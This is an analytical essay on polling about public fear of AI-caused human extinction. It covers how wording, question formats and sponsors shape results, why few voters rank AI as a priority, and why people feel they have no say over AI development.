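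Ranked questions also distort results, because each choice uses up a slot. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI, even though Democrats are more likely to say they are concerned about it. This is probably because 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The six-point difference could be chance, but Rethink Priorities saw the same pattern in the United States in 2023, and in Britain among voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party. Campaigners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which party fears AI more, depending on whether they relied on rankings or on questions about concern.

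### What people mean by "likely" and "concerned"

In the April 2023 YouGov survey, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% thought the same of an act of God, and 44% of AI. The first two figures add up to 132%, so at least 32% of people must have called both causes likely. Humanity can end only once, so these people can't have meant that each was more probable than not, unless they thought both could be involved in the same extinction. For many respondents, "somewhat likely" seems to mean something like "a real possibility", so a headline like "Americans expect AI to destroy humanity" overstates what they said.

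That 44% also came from a question with no deadline, so it could include people who were thinking of extinction centuries from now. In the same month, Rethink Priorities asked about two fixed periods and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The deadline may not explain the whole gap between 22% and 44%, because Rethink Priorities' scale used "moderately" likely and the other poll's used "somewhat" likely. But the 9% and 22% come from the same survey and scale, so different wording can't explain the gap between them.

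The verb in the question also matters. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). YouGov asks about the possibility that AI "will cause the end" of the human race. It also asks "How concerned, if at all", which makes it clear that it is acceptable not to be concerned. Roser describes the 73% as people who believe there is a risk, which is a reasonable inference, but Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than belief.

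It is also unclear what people mean by "concerned". Rethink Priorities notes that they could mean how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. If they mean how bad it would be, almost everyone ought to be very concerned. To measure anxiety, Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. The estimate was 68% that June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Both surveys took place before most people had used a chatbot regularly, and they probably understate worry in 2026. Even so, more people will probably still say they are concerned when asked than worry on an ordinary day.

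### Asking for a number

Even when a poll avoids vague words by asking for a percentage, journalists can truthfully report very different numbers from it. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, raised by a minority who gave very large numbers, while the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

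Rethink Priorities warns that people who answer with a percentage may not understand what it implies, and that how a question is posed could easily sway them. The most dramatic example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States according to Williams. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same group to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the lifetime chance of dying by lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median estimate was then 1 in 30 million.

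The first answer is 600,000 times as large as the second. The examples may have pulled people toward tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them toward whole numbers between 1 and 99. These respondents can't have had a precise probability in their heads. They may have thought something like "possible but very unlikely" and looked for a number that sounded right in the format they were given. A public estimate of 15% is therefore of little use as a probability, though it may be more useful for comparing groups of people who answered the same question.

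### The pull toward yes

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which is called acquiescence bias. This bias is probably stronger on subjects people have thought little about. The October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll seems to show a good deal of it. Android Central reports that 61% of the 1,770 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

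At least 24% of respondents must have said that both were likely. Those answers don't necessarily conflict, since a system might escape control without being smarter than people, and someone torn between two futures could call each somewhat likely. Still, it is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans had either thought in mind. Some were probably inclined to say yes to whatever they were asked, and the same tendency may have inflated the 53% who expected AI to destroy humanity.

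Asking people whether they support a statement, instead of whether they agree with it, doesn't necessarily stop agreeable respondents from just saying yes. When Rethink Priorities showed people the Center for AI Safety's statement, 59% agreed with it and 58% supported it, but both questions asked people to approve of a statement. A better method is to make people choose between opposing claims, so that they can't simply agree. Quinnipiac did this when it asked whether people worried more about humans using AI or about autonomous AI agents.

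### Who commissions the poll, and who answers it

Many AI polls come from groups that want a particular policy. For example, the August 2023 survey in which three quarters of voters saw a possible threat to human existence came from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulating AI. In its polling, 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, 11 points more than Rethink Priorities had estimated for all adults in June. The sponsor may account for part of that gap, but voters also differ from adults as a whole, and 12% of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose a neutral option.

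A poll's sponsor can choose favorable wording and put alarming questions first. It can also publish only the results it likes, which is harder to detect. YouGov's August 2025 release notes that the survey included 66 other questions whose results it doesn't report. That is probably innocent, since pollsters often combine unrelated subjects in one survey, but an advocacy group or AI company could hide an unwelcome result the same way. Rethink Priorities says no candidate or party committee funds it, but for polls on AI, funding from companies or advocates would matter more.

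But sponsorship alone doesn't explain the high numbers. Quinnipiac is a university and got 73% with a loosely worded question. Pollsters with no apparent motive to skew the results can also get very different answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48% that April. The most likely reasons are that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answers to choose from, although Rethink Priorities was unsure what had caused the gap.

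Results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser excludes opt-in panels and cites an opt-in poll in which one in five adults under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to people it had recruited at random, only 3% did. Careless or joking respondents distort small percentages most, so they could account for much of a figure like the 4% who ranked AI first, but not for most of a 45% or a 53%. The 73% came from Quinnipiac, which calls random phone numbers rather than using an opt-in panel.

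### Are these real beliefs?

Skeptics argue that most people have no opinion about AI ending the human race until a pollster asks for one. They say people make up an answer on the spot, would answer differently if the question were worded differently, and aren't influenced by that answer when they vote. Rethink Priorities, which takes the danger seriously, calls such answers pseudo-opinions.

Agreement between polls, the usual defense of their results, is weaker evidence than it seems. Several pollsters have found large shares of Americans worried about extinction, and YouGov got 46% twice in one month from quite different surveys. But if everyone answered by tossing a coin, every large poll would also agree, at about 50%. Roser's five surveys, which all recruited people at random and found more Americans negative than positive about AI, have a similar limit, since a shared habit of complaining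 about new technology could produce the same agreement. They also concern AI in general rather than extinction.

Better evidence comes from differences that random answers wouldn't produce. People in the 2023 YouGov survey were far more concerned about nuclear weapons than about aliens, and Britons ranked nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and objects from space ahead of AI whether or not they were given a list. In Rethink Priorities' data, Americans who thought extinction from AI more likely were also more supportive of an AI pause. That correlation could come partly from people who say yes to everything. But yes-saying can't easily explain why YouGov found that concern rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and stayed flat among conservatives, so people's answers depend partly on events or politics.

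Some people might also be too embarrassed to tell a pollster what they believe. Rethink Priorities tested this in April 2023 by asking people how many *other* Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people are franker about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. People may have been holding back slightly, or they may just be bad at guessing what others think.

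The answers seem to reflect real but loosely held attitudes. Most people seem to have a sense of whether AI is dangerous, but the percentage a poll finds depends on how the question is worded. To test this directly, pollsters could ask the same people the same question several months apart. YouGov selects new respondents for each survey, so it can't tell whether the 46% who were concerned in 2023 are largely the same people as the 45% in April 2026, or whether millions of Americans have started or stopped worrying while the total barely changed.

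## Why do so few people who fear extinction treat it as a political priority?

Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to cause human extinction and what their top two issues were. According to Jain, 27% called extinction likely, 6% listed AI as a top issue, and 25% called extinction likely but didn't list AI.

Because 27% of voters thought extinction likely and only 6% listed AI, at least 21% had to hold that belief without listing AI. The actual figure was 25%, so only about 2% of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, both thought extinction likely and listed AI. If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6% would have given both by chance (27% of 6%).

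Believing that extinction was likely seems to have made surprisingly little difference to whether people listed AI. About 7% of believers did (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because these small numbers are rounded, believers could have been up to three times as likely as others to list AI, but even then about nine in ten of them would have left it out.

The poll's headline overstates the result by saying these voters "don't care". The poll counts someone who would have put AI third the same as someone who never thinks about it. About two thirds of the voters who did list AI hadn't called extinction likely, so they were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

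AI also ranked low in Europe a year earlier. For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic and want campaigners to talk less about extinction, so they have some stake in the result, but pollsters with no such stake have found much the same.

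### Did AI become a bigger issue after September 2026?

Pollsters began to treat AI as a possible top issue some months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In December 2025, Echelon Insights (2025), a polling firm, asked voters for the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country, and AI wasn't among the 15 options. The same question included AI in the May and July results published by Puck (2026), a news company, and in the June results published by Echelon Insights (2026). Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts, also offered AI for the first time in May. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on two October surveys, one from Gallup and one from AP-NORC, a research center run jointly by the Associated Press and the survey organization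 NORC.

| When (2026) | Reported by | What people chose or rated | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5–14 | Navigator Research | One top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption 15%, housing 1% |
| May | Puck | The two biggest issues today | 4% | Cost of living 52% |
| June | Echelon Insights | The two biggest issues today | 4% | Cost of living 46% |
| July | Puck | The two biggest issues today | 4% | Cost of living 45% |
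| Oct. 8–12 | EconoTimes (AP-NORC) | Issues important to their vote | 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69% |
| Oct. 1–19 | EconoTimes (Gallup) | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data center construction only) | Iran 47% |

The jump from 4% in July to 35% in October mostly reflects a change in the question. AP-NORC let people name many issues, and the shares naming the economy and the cost of living alone add up to 169%. The 35% still suggests that AI matters somewhat to the votes of about a third of adults when they don't have to give up another issue to name it. But there is no earlier result from the same question to show whether that share rose.

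Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem would be a better test because its wording stays the same. But the latest survey in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table began on September 1, 2026, a week before Coxon resigned, so it was too early to measure the warnings' effect.

In the November midterms, well after the warnings, the AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 4 in 10 called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026), which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for everything else. Voters in NBC's exit polls were also most concerned with economics (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). There is no sign that AI, let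 alone extinction, decided the national result, though AI could have gained some importance lower down the list.

### Extinction, jobs and data centers

When AI came up in the elections, the subject was usually data centers, the warehouses full of computers that run it. Big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes up a physical location.

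The clearest case is the Senate race in Ohio, where data centers were a campaign issue and the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted. In an exit poll by CBS News (2026), people who opposed data centers in their community voted for Brown. It is hard to tell how many did so because of data centers, since Brown also had big leads among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, many of whom would have voted for him anyway.

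GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) predicted that AI would become an issue for voters through its effect on jobs and through data centers' effect on electricity prices. Worry about both has grown. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that the share of American workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. Americans have also become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

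A person worried about any of these things could be among the 35% in AP-NORC's October poll. Counting them all as voters moved by extinction would be a mistake, because a politician can often satisfy them without making advanced AI any safer. Moving a data center to another county or making its owner pay for the power lines would settle many local complaints. People who fear extinction sometimes join these campaigns, partly because blocking enough data centers might slow AI development, but companies can build elsewhere.

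Some polls have come closer to the extinction question without measuring priority. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September AP-NORC poll in which most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But respondents could say the government should prioritize human control of AI without placing it above health care or any other issue.

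### Why the fear doesn't become a priority

One explanation is that the danger seems distant or has no date. Gallup (2026), Echelon and Puck all asked about the country's problems or issues "today". Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2045 can sensibly name rent as the biggest problem today.

AI may rank much higher among people's concerns when a survey asks about the next five years instead of today. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for their top concerns over that period, and just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration. In July, American voters had put immigration far ahead of AI among today's issues, by 18% to 4%. The surveys also differ in countries and format, which may explain some of the difference, and concern about "AI development" includes concern about jobs.

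Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, and the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in internet searches. People rarely searched for "AI extinction", even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

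But distance in time may not fully explain the low priority. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, which is close, yet two months later voters' top issues were still the economy and the state of democracy. Perhaps most people never heard the date or didn't believe it.

Another possible reason is that people have more urgent problems. Alec Tyson of the polling company Ipsos, quoted by the website techyes, says there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for top issues, and that AI isn't yet an acute enough concern to become one. Voters had many other concerns in 2026. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that energy prices in September were 20.4% higher than a year earlier, and that half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and half said the same of health care. The Iran war ranked next in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This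 Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries, found that people's day-to-day experiences also shaped what they saw as their country's main problem.

Climate change also ranks low as a political priority, though many people fear it could cause extinction. In 2023, YouGov found 52% of Americans concerned that climate change could end the human race, but in Puck's July survey only 6% of voters named the environment and climate change as a top-two issue. AI's 4% therefore looks fairly normal. But competition from other issues doesn't explain as well why, in The Argument's poll, voters who believed in the extinction risk were hardly more likely than others to list AI. Everyone could choose only two issues, which should have lowered both groups' figures without making them nearly equal.

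Voters may also see no clear difference between the parties on AI. A voter who fears AI but thinks both candidates would handle it the same way has no reason to choose between them on that issue. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI in a September *New York Times*/Siena poll. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that worries about AI cross party lines, and techyes notes that 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed large data center projects were Republicans.

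But a party divide isn't enough to make an issue rank high. The parties have disagreed for decades about climate change, abortion and guns, yet in July abortion and gun rights each got 2%, less than AI. Democratic voters are now much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov. If Democratic politicians follow them, AI may soon become a partisan issue without becoming a top one.

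Finally, many people may not hold the belief firmly enough for it to affect their priorities. This explanation fits The Argument's figures best, but the figures would look much the same if people firmly believed in extinction but expected it far in the future. Some people may also leave AI out of their priorities because they feel they can't influence it, or because they avoid thinking about death.

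Pollsters could separate these explanations fairly cheaply:

- To test distance, they could ask a random half of respondents about the biggest issue today and the other half about the next ten years. If distance matters, AI should rise in the second version, and most of all among people who think extinction likely.
- To test competition from other problems, they could let people list five issues instead of two. Believers should then list AI much more often than other people do. AI should also climb in the regular polls when prices settle down.
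- To test the party explanation, they could compare believers in races where the candidates disagree about AI safety with believers in races where they agree. The Ohio race offers this only for data centers.
- To test weak belief, they could check whether people who call extinction likely in two surveys some months apart list AI more often than people who change their answer.

Without such tests, distance and weak belief look like the better explanations, mostly because competition and party don't explain why believers differed so little from everyone else. This is a guess, since it rests on about 60 people in one poll.

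### Why a low ranking matters

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few people care much about an issue, elites and institutions influence policy more than public opinion does. Part of the reason is that a representative can oppose the majority on such an issue and lose few votes. In a district with 300,000 voters, 258,000 would support independent safety standards for AI if the district matched the 86% of adults Quinnipiac found in September. But if only 4% rank AI among their two top issues, about 12,000 might vote on it. Many of them already support the other party or care more about their first-choice issue, so a representative who votes against the standards could lose only a few thousand votes. An AI company, meanwhile, may care about that one vote in Congress more than almost anything else the representative does that year, and it can pay for lobbyists and advertising.

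Trippenbach and colleagues point to the cryptocurrency industry's political success in the United States and to new super PACs that aim to elect legislators inclined to avoid AI regulation. Super PACs are groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Trippenbach and colleagues propose making AI matter more to voters by focusing on dangers closer to their daily lives, and messages about jobs and children did best in their own test.

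AI doesn't necessarily have to become a top issue for most voters, though, because a small group can have influence if its members are organized and vote on the issue. Gun rights ranked below AI in July, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count gun rights among the causes that campaigners have put on the political agenda. Rankings can also be a poor guide to what happens after a shock. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, would hurt Republicans in 2022.

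For now, congressional staff don't seem to expect that kind of pressure. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93% named inflation and the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centers, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican offices.

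## Why do people feel they have no say over AI?

No major poll seems to have asked people whether they could influence what happens with AI. A pollster would only need to adapt one of the standard questions on political efficacy, which are decades old. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, say it is essential to understand whether people "feel they influence AI's development". But the results they report, from 2,519 American adults, cover only AI's risks, benefits, funding and morality.

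A single survey question wouldn't show why people feel they have no say over AI. Some may believe that Congress could stop a dangerous AI project but would never do it for people like them. Others may trust their senator but think no American law could stop a Chinese lab. Both groups would say they have no say over AI. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask separately about people's own actions, elections, and what government can do.

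The closest thing to a direct measure of this feeling is about control over AI in daily life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) found in June 2025 that 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier. Many of them were probably thinking of the AI they encounter when they apply for a job or phone their bank. That loss of control is real, but it differs from having no say over whether a company builds superintelligence, because even someone who kept AI out of their own life entirely would die if it caused human extinction.

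A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, suggests that people feel excluded from decisions about AI. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 84% of respondents feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies first when regulating AI. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, describes a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and many wanted the public to have more of a voice.

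The Seismic Foundation found that people expect AI to make their lives worse "in deeply personal ways", for instance by eroding relationships. This fits the idea that people see AI as something that happens to them. But people can expect harm and still feel able to prevent it, and Seismic concluded from the same survey that the public was ready to mobilize.

### Who people think is in charge

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent their interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. In April 2025 the figures were 5%, 37% and 54%.

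The ten-point rise in "no" is too large to be chance, and it roughly matches an eight-point fall in the share who said they didn't know enough. Among people who gave a definite answer, the split hardly changed: 88% said no in 2025 and 90% in 2026. More Americans seem to be forming an opinion about who runs AI, and nearly all of them seem to be settling on "no". Learning more about AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because the share who said they knew a good amount or a great deal about it was 47% in the first poll and 45% in the second.

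Quinnipiac didn't ask the same question about other industries, so it is hard to know whether 5% is unusually low. Few people would say that oil companies or banks represent their interests either. The question was also about whose interests AI's leaders serve, so the answers don't show whether people think they could influence those leaders.

Trust in the leaders of AI companies was just as low in September, after the public warnings from Anthropic researchers. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Repeated surveys about businesses don't show a collapse in trust. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, not just the companies that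 develop it.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Few respondents would probably side with the billionaires, whatever they thought about AI. The same voters put AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so even people who sincerely want the public to decide may not want it enough to do much about it.

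For people who trust neither party on AI, switching their vote isn't an obvious way to get a say. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job and 21% trusted the Republican Party, according to Labow. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough.

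### Does AI seem too complicated?

AI is a subject full of mathematics and jargon, which may make people feel they aren't competent to take part, a feeling known as low internal efficacy. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Eom and colleagues asked people how future public debate on AI policy should be divided between the science and the public's values, and the average answer was 57% science and 42% values. People who see AI policy as mainly scientific may well leave it to scientists, but the near-even split suggests that most people don't see it as purely technical.

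But AI experts have some of the same complaints. Pew Research Center (2025) found that both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. If ignorance were the main reason people feel powerless, the experts should have felt much less powerless.

Greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, according to Kennedy and colleagues, and the desire for more control grew over the same period. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

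None of this measures internal efficacy. A person can know a lot about neural networks and have no idea how to talk to a senator's office, and the reverse is also common. Complexity probably keeps some people quiet, especially those who expect a lawmaker's staff to quiz them. But it can't explain why experts share so much of the public's unease. People have also held and expressed strong views about nuclear weapons without knowing any nuclear physics.

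### Distrust of government

Many more surveys address external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself, though mostly through questions about whether government is doing its job. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

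These figures measure dissatisfaction, which is different from powerlessness. People who think the government is doing too little have good reason to call their lawmakers if they believe a few hundred calls would change that, but much less reason if they think the government can't or won't do better. Questions about confidence are a better guide to that second belief. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the shares of respondents with little or no confidence in government and in companies on AI, from surveys in 2024 and February 2026.

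| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

(The party columns include people who lean toward a party.)

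Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Republicans became nine points less doubtful about the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats became 20 points more doubtful. Much of what people say about government and AI therefore seems to depend on who is president. The two parties' views on companies also moved in opposite directions, by six or seven points, even though control of the industry hadn't changed. Perhaps Democrats had come to associate AI companies with the administration.

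Party loyalty only partly explains the lack of confidence in AI regulation, though. More than half of each party lacked confidence even when its own president was in office (54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026). A change of president would probably restore confidence among some supporters of one party and reduce it among some supporters of the other.

Confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly has also declined less clearly than some reports suggest. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Americans as increasingly doubtful because the share of confident voters fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in a January 2026 Fox News poll, but a three-point drop could easily be chance.

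### Would AI go ahead whatever anyone did?

People who trust the government and understand AI may still see no point in acting if they think nobody can stop it. Pollsters don't seem to have asked people directly whether AI's development is inevitable. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* concludes that Americans see AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", based on an Ipsos poll in which 63% said AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future.

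At least 26% must have given both answers, which does look like resignation. Similarly, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* found that 48% of people in Britain would rather avoid AI, but only 26% disagreed that they would use it in the future, so at least 22% would rather avoid AI but didn't rule out using it. But people's expectation that they will use a product is weak evidence of what they think governments could do about superintelligence. An accountant may be sure that next year's software will have a chatbot in it and still think that Congress could ban the most dangerous research right away.

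The idea has clearer support among people who testify to lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often treated AI's development as unavoidable. One line from the hearings was that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study argues that this assumption spares legislators the hard work of writing laws that would really shape the technology. Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling, because a pause won't happen if every senator who might vote for it drops the idea, expecting it to fail.

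A more specific version of the argument is that any company or country that slows down will lose to a rival that doesn't. Jacob Coxon gave this as the reason worried researchers stay in their jobs. It is harder to answer than a general claim of inevitability, because every company could prefer that they all stop and still have good reason not to stop alone.

Most Americans don't seem to find competition with China a decisive reason against restraint. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. When Quinnipiac asked all adults what US companies should do about the pace, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People who want companies to stop or slow down probably don't think it would be completely pointless, although some may have answered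 as if China weren't a competitor. The two parties also disagree about how much priority the government should give to competition with other countries, according to Labow, so the argument about rivals probably discourages some voters more than others.

### The power of companies

The public can't vote out the leaders of the companies that build advanced AI. A customer can cancel a subscription, but one cancellation makes no noticeable difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

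In Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers like them to companies and employers. Focus groups can't tell us how common this worry is, but it is hardly surprising when many people who run businesses also seem to worry about depending on a few AI suppliers. In a survey the essay reports, 86% of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems and data they use should be a priority for their business, and 56% were concerned that competitors would benefit from models trained on their company's data.

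Corporate power and distrust of government are hard to separate as causes. The 84% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey who feared that their government would favor the companies were worried about both. There is more evidence for this suspicion as a cause than for AI's complexity or its perceived inevitability, though that is partly because pollsters have often asked about trust but rarely about inevitability.

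### How much of this is specific to AI?

Americans felt ignored by politicians long before ChatGPT. In 2023, Pew found that about seven in ten thought constituents had too little influence over decisions in Congress, and about eight in ten thought big campaign donors had too much. Pew has also found that the share who trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time has stayed at around 30% or lower since 2007. Ipsos' *America's AI Angst* attributes some of the nervousness about AI to most Americans' existing feeling that the rich and powerful have rigged the economy.

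The government's ratings on AI look ordinary compared with these figures. 67% of people have little or no confidence in it to regulate AI, so up to a third have at least some, which is about as many as trust the government in general. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign that people distrust the government more on AI than they do in general. A campaign to convince people that their representative will listen on AI mostly has to overcome a general belief that representatives don't listen.

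Some of this feeling does seem specific to AI. Nearly half of Americans don't feel they know enough to say whether the people leading AI represent them, which would be an unusual answer about Congress. The share who feel unrepresented grew by ten percentage points in under a year, while general distrust has been high for nearly two decades. The speed of AI may also matter. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, and people who expect a law to take years may doubt it can arrive in time.

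Pollsters could settle much of this by asking the same people both the standard question about having a say in government and a version about AI. If nearly everyone gave the same answer to both, the sense of having no say over AI would just be part of a general political alienation.

### Are people right to feel this way?

At least in Britain, the AI industry has far more access to ministers than other groups do. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures to count meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They found at least 530. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held 314 of these, or about five a week. In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry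 voices accounted for 28.

The two belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, a group campaigning against the development of superintelligence, so they had a motive to find a large number. But the disclosures are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The count probably understates the industry's contact with government because it leaves out meetings with special advisers and informal conversations.

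It is much less clear what the meetings achieved. As lgonza acknowledges, meeting companies is part of a minister's job. A technology department will naturally see many technology companies, just as an agriculture department sees many farmers, and some of the 530 meetings may have been about new offices or software for hospitals. A count for another industry would help to show whether 8.7 to 1 is unusual. Without one, the figures show only that AI companies get far more of ministers' time than anyone else does, not how much the companies gain from it.

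Governments also invite public comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three of these consultations. Australia received 510 submissions and Colombia 73. A 2024 US consultation on whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models received 326, or about one for every million residents. None of the three governments advertised widely, and officials gave little sign that they had used the comments.

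Individuals sent 241 of the 326 American comments and companies sent 30, a ratio of eight to one that is almost the reverse of the one in British ministers' offices. Outnumbering companies doesn't seem to have helped individuals much. These individuals also weren't a cross-section of the worried public. Anonymous commenters, for example, strongly favored openly available AI, which many people who fear extinction consider dangerous because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. An official who read every comment would still not have learned what most Americans think. And because so few people commented, we can't tell from these consultations how officials would react to 300,000 comments instead of 300.

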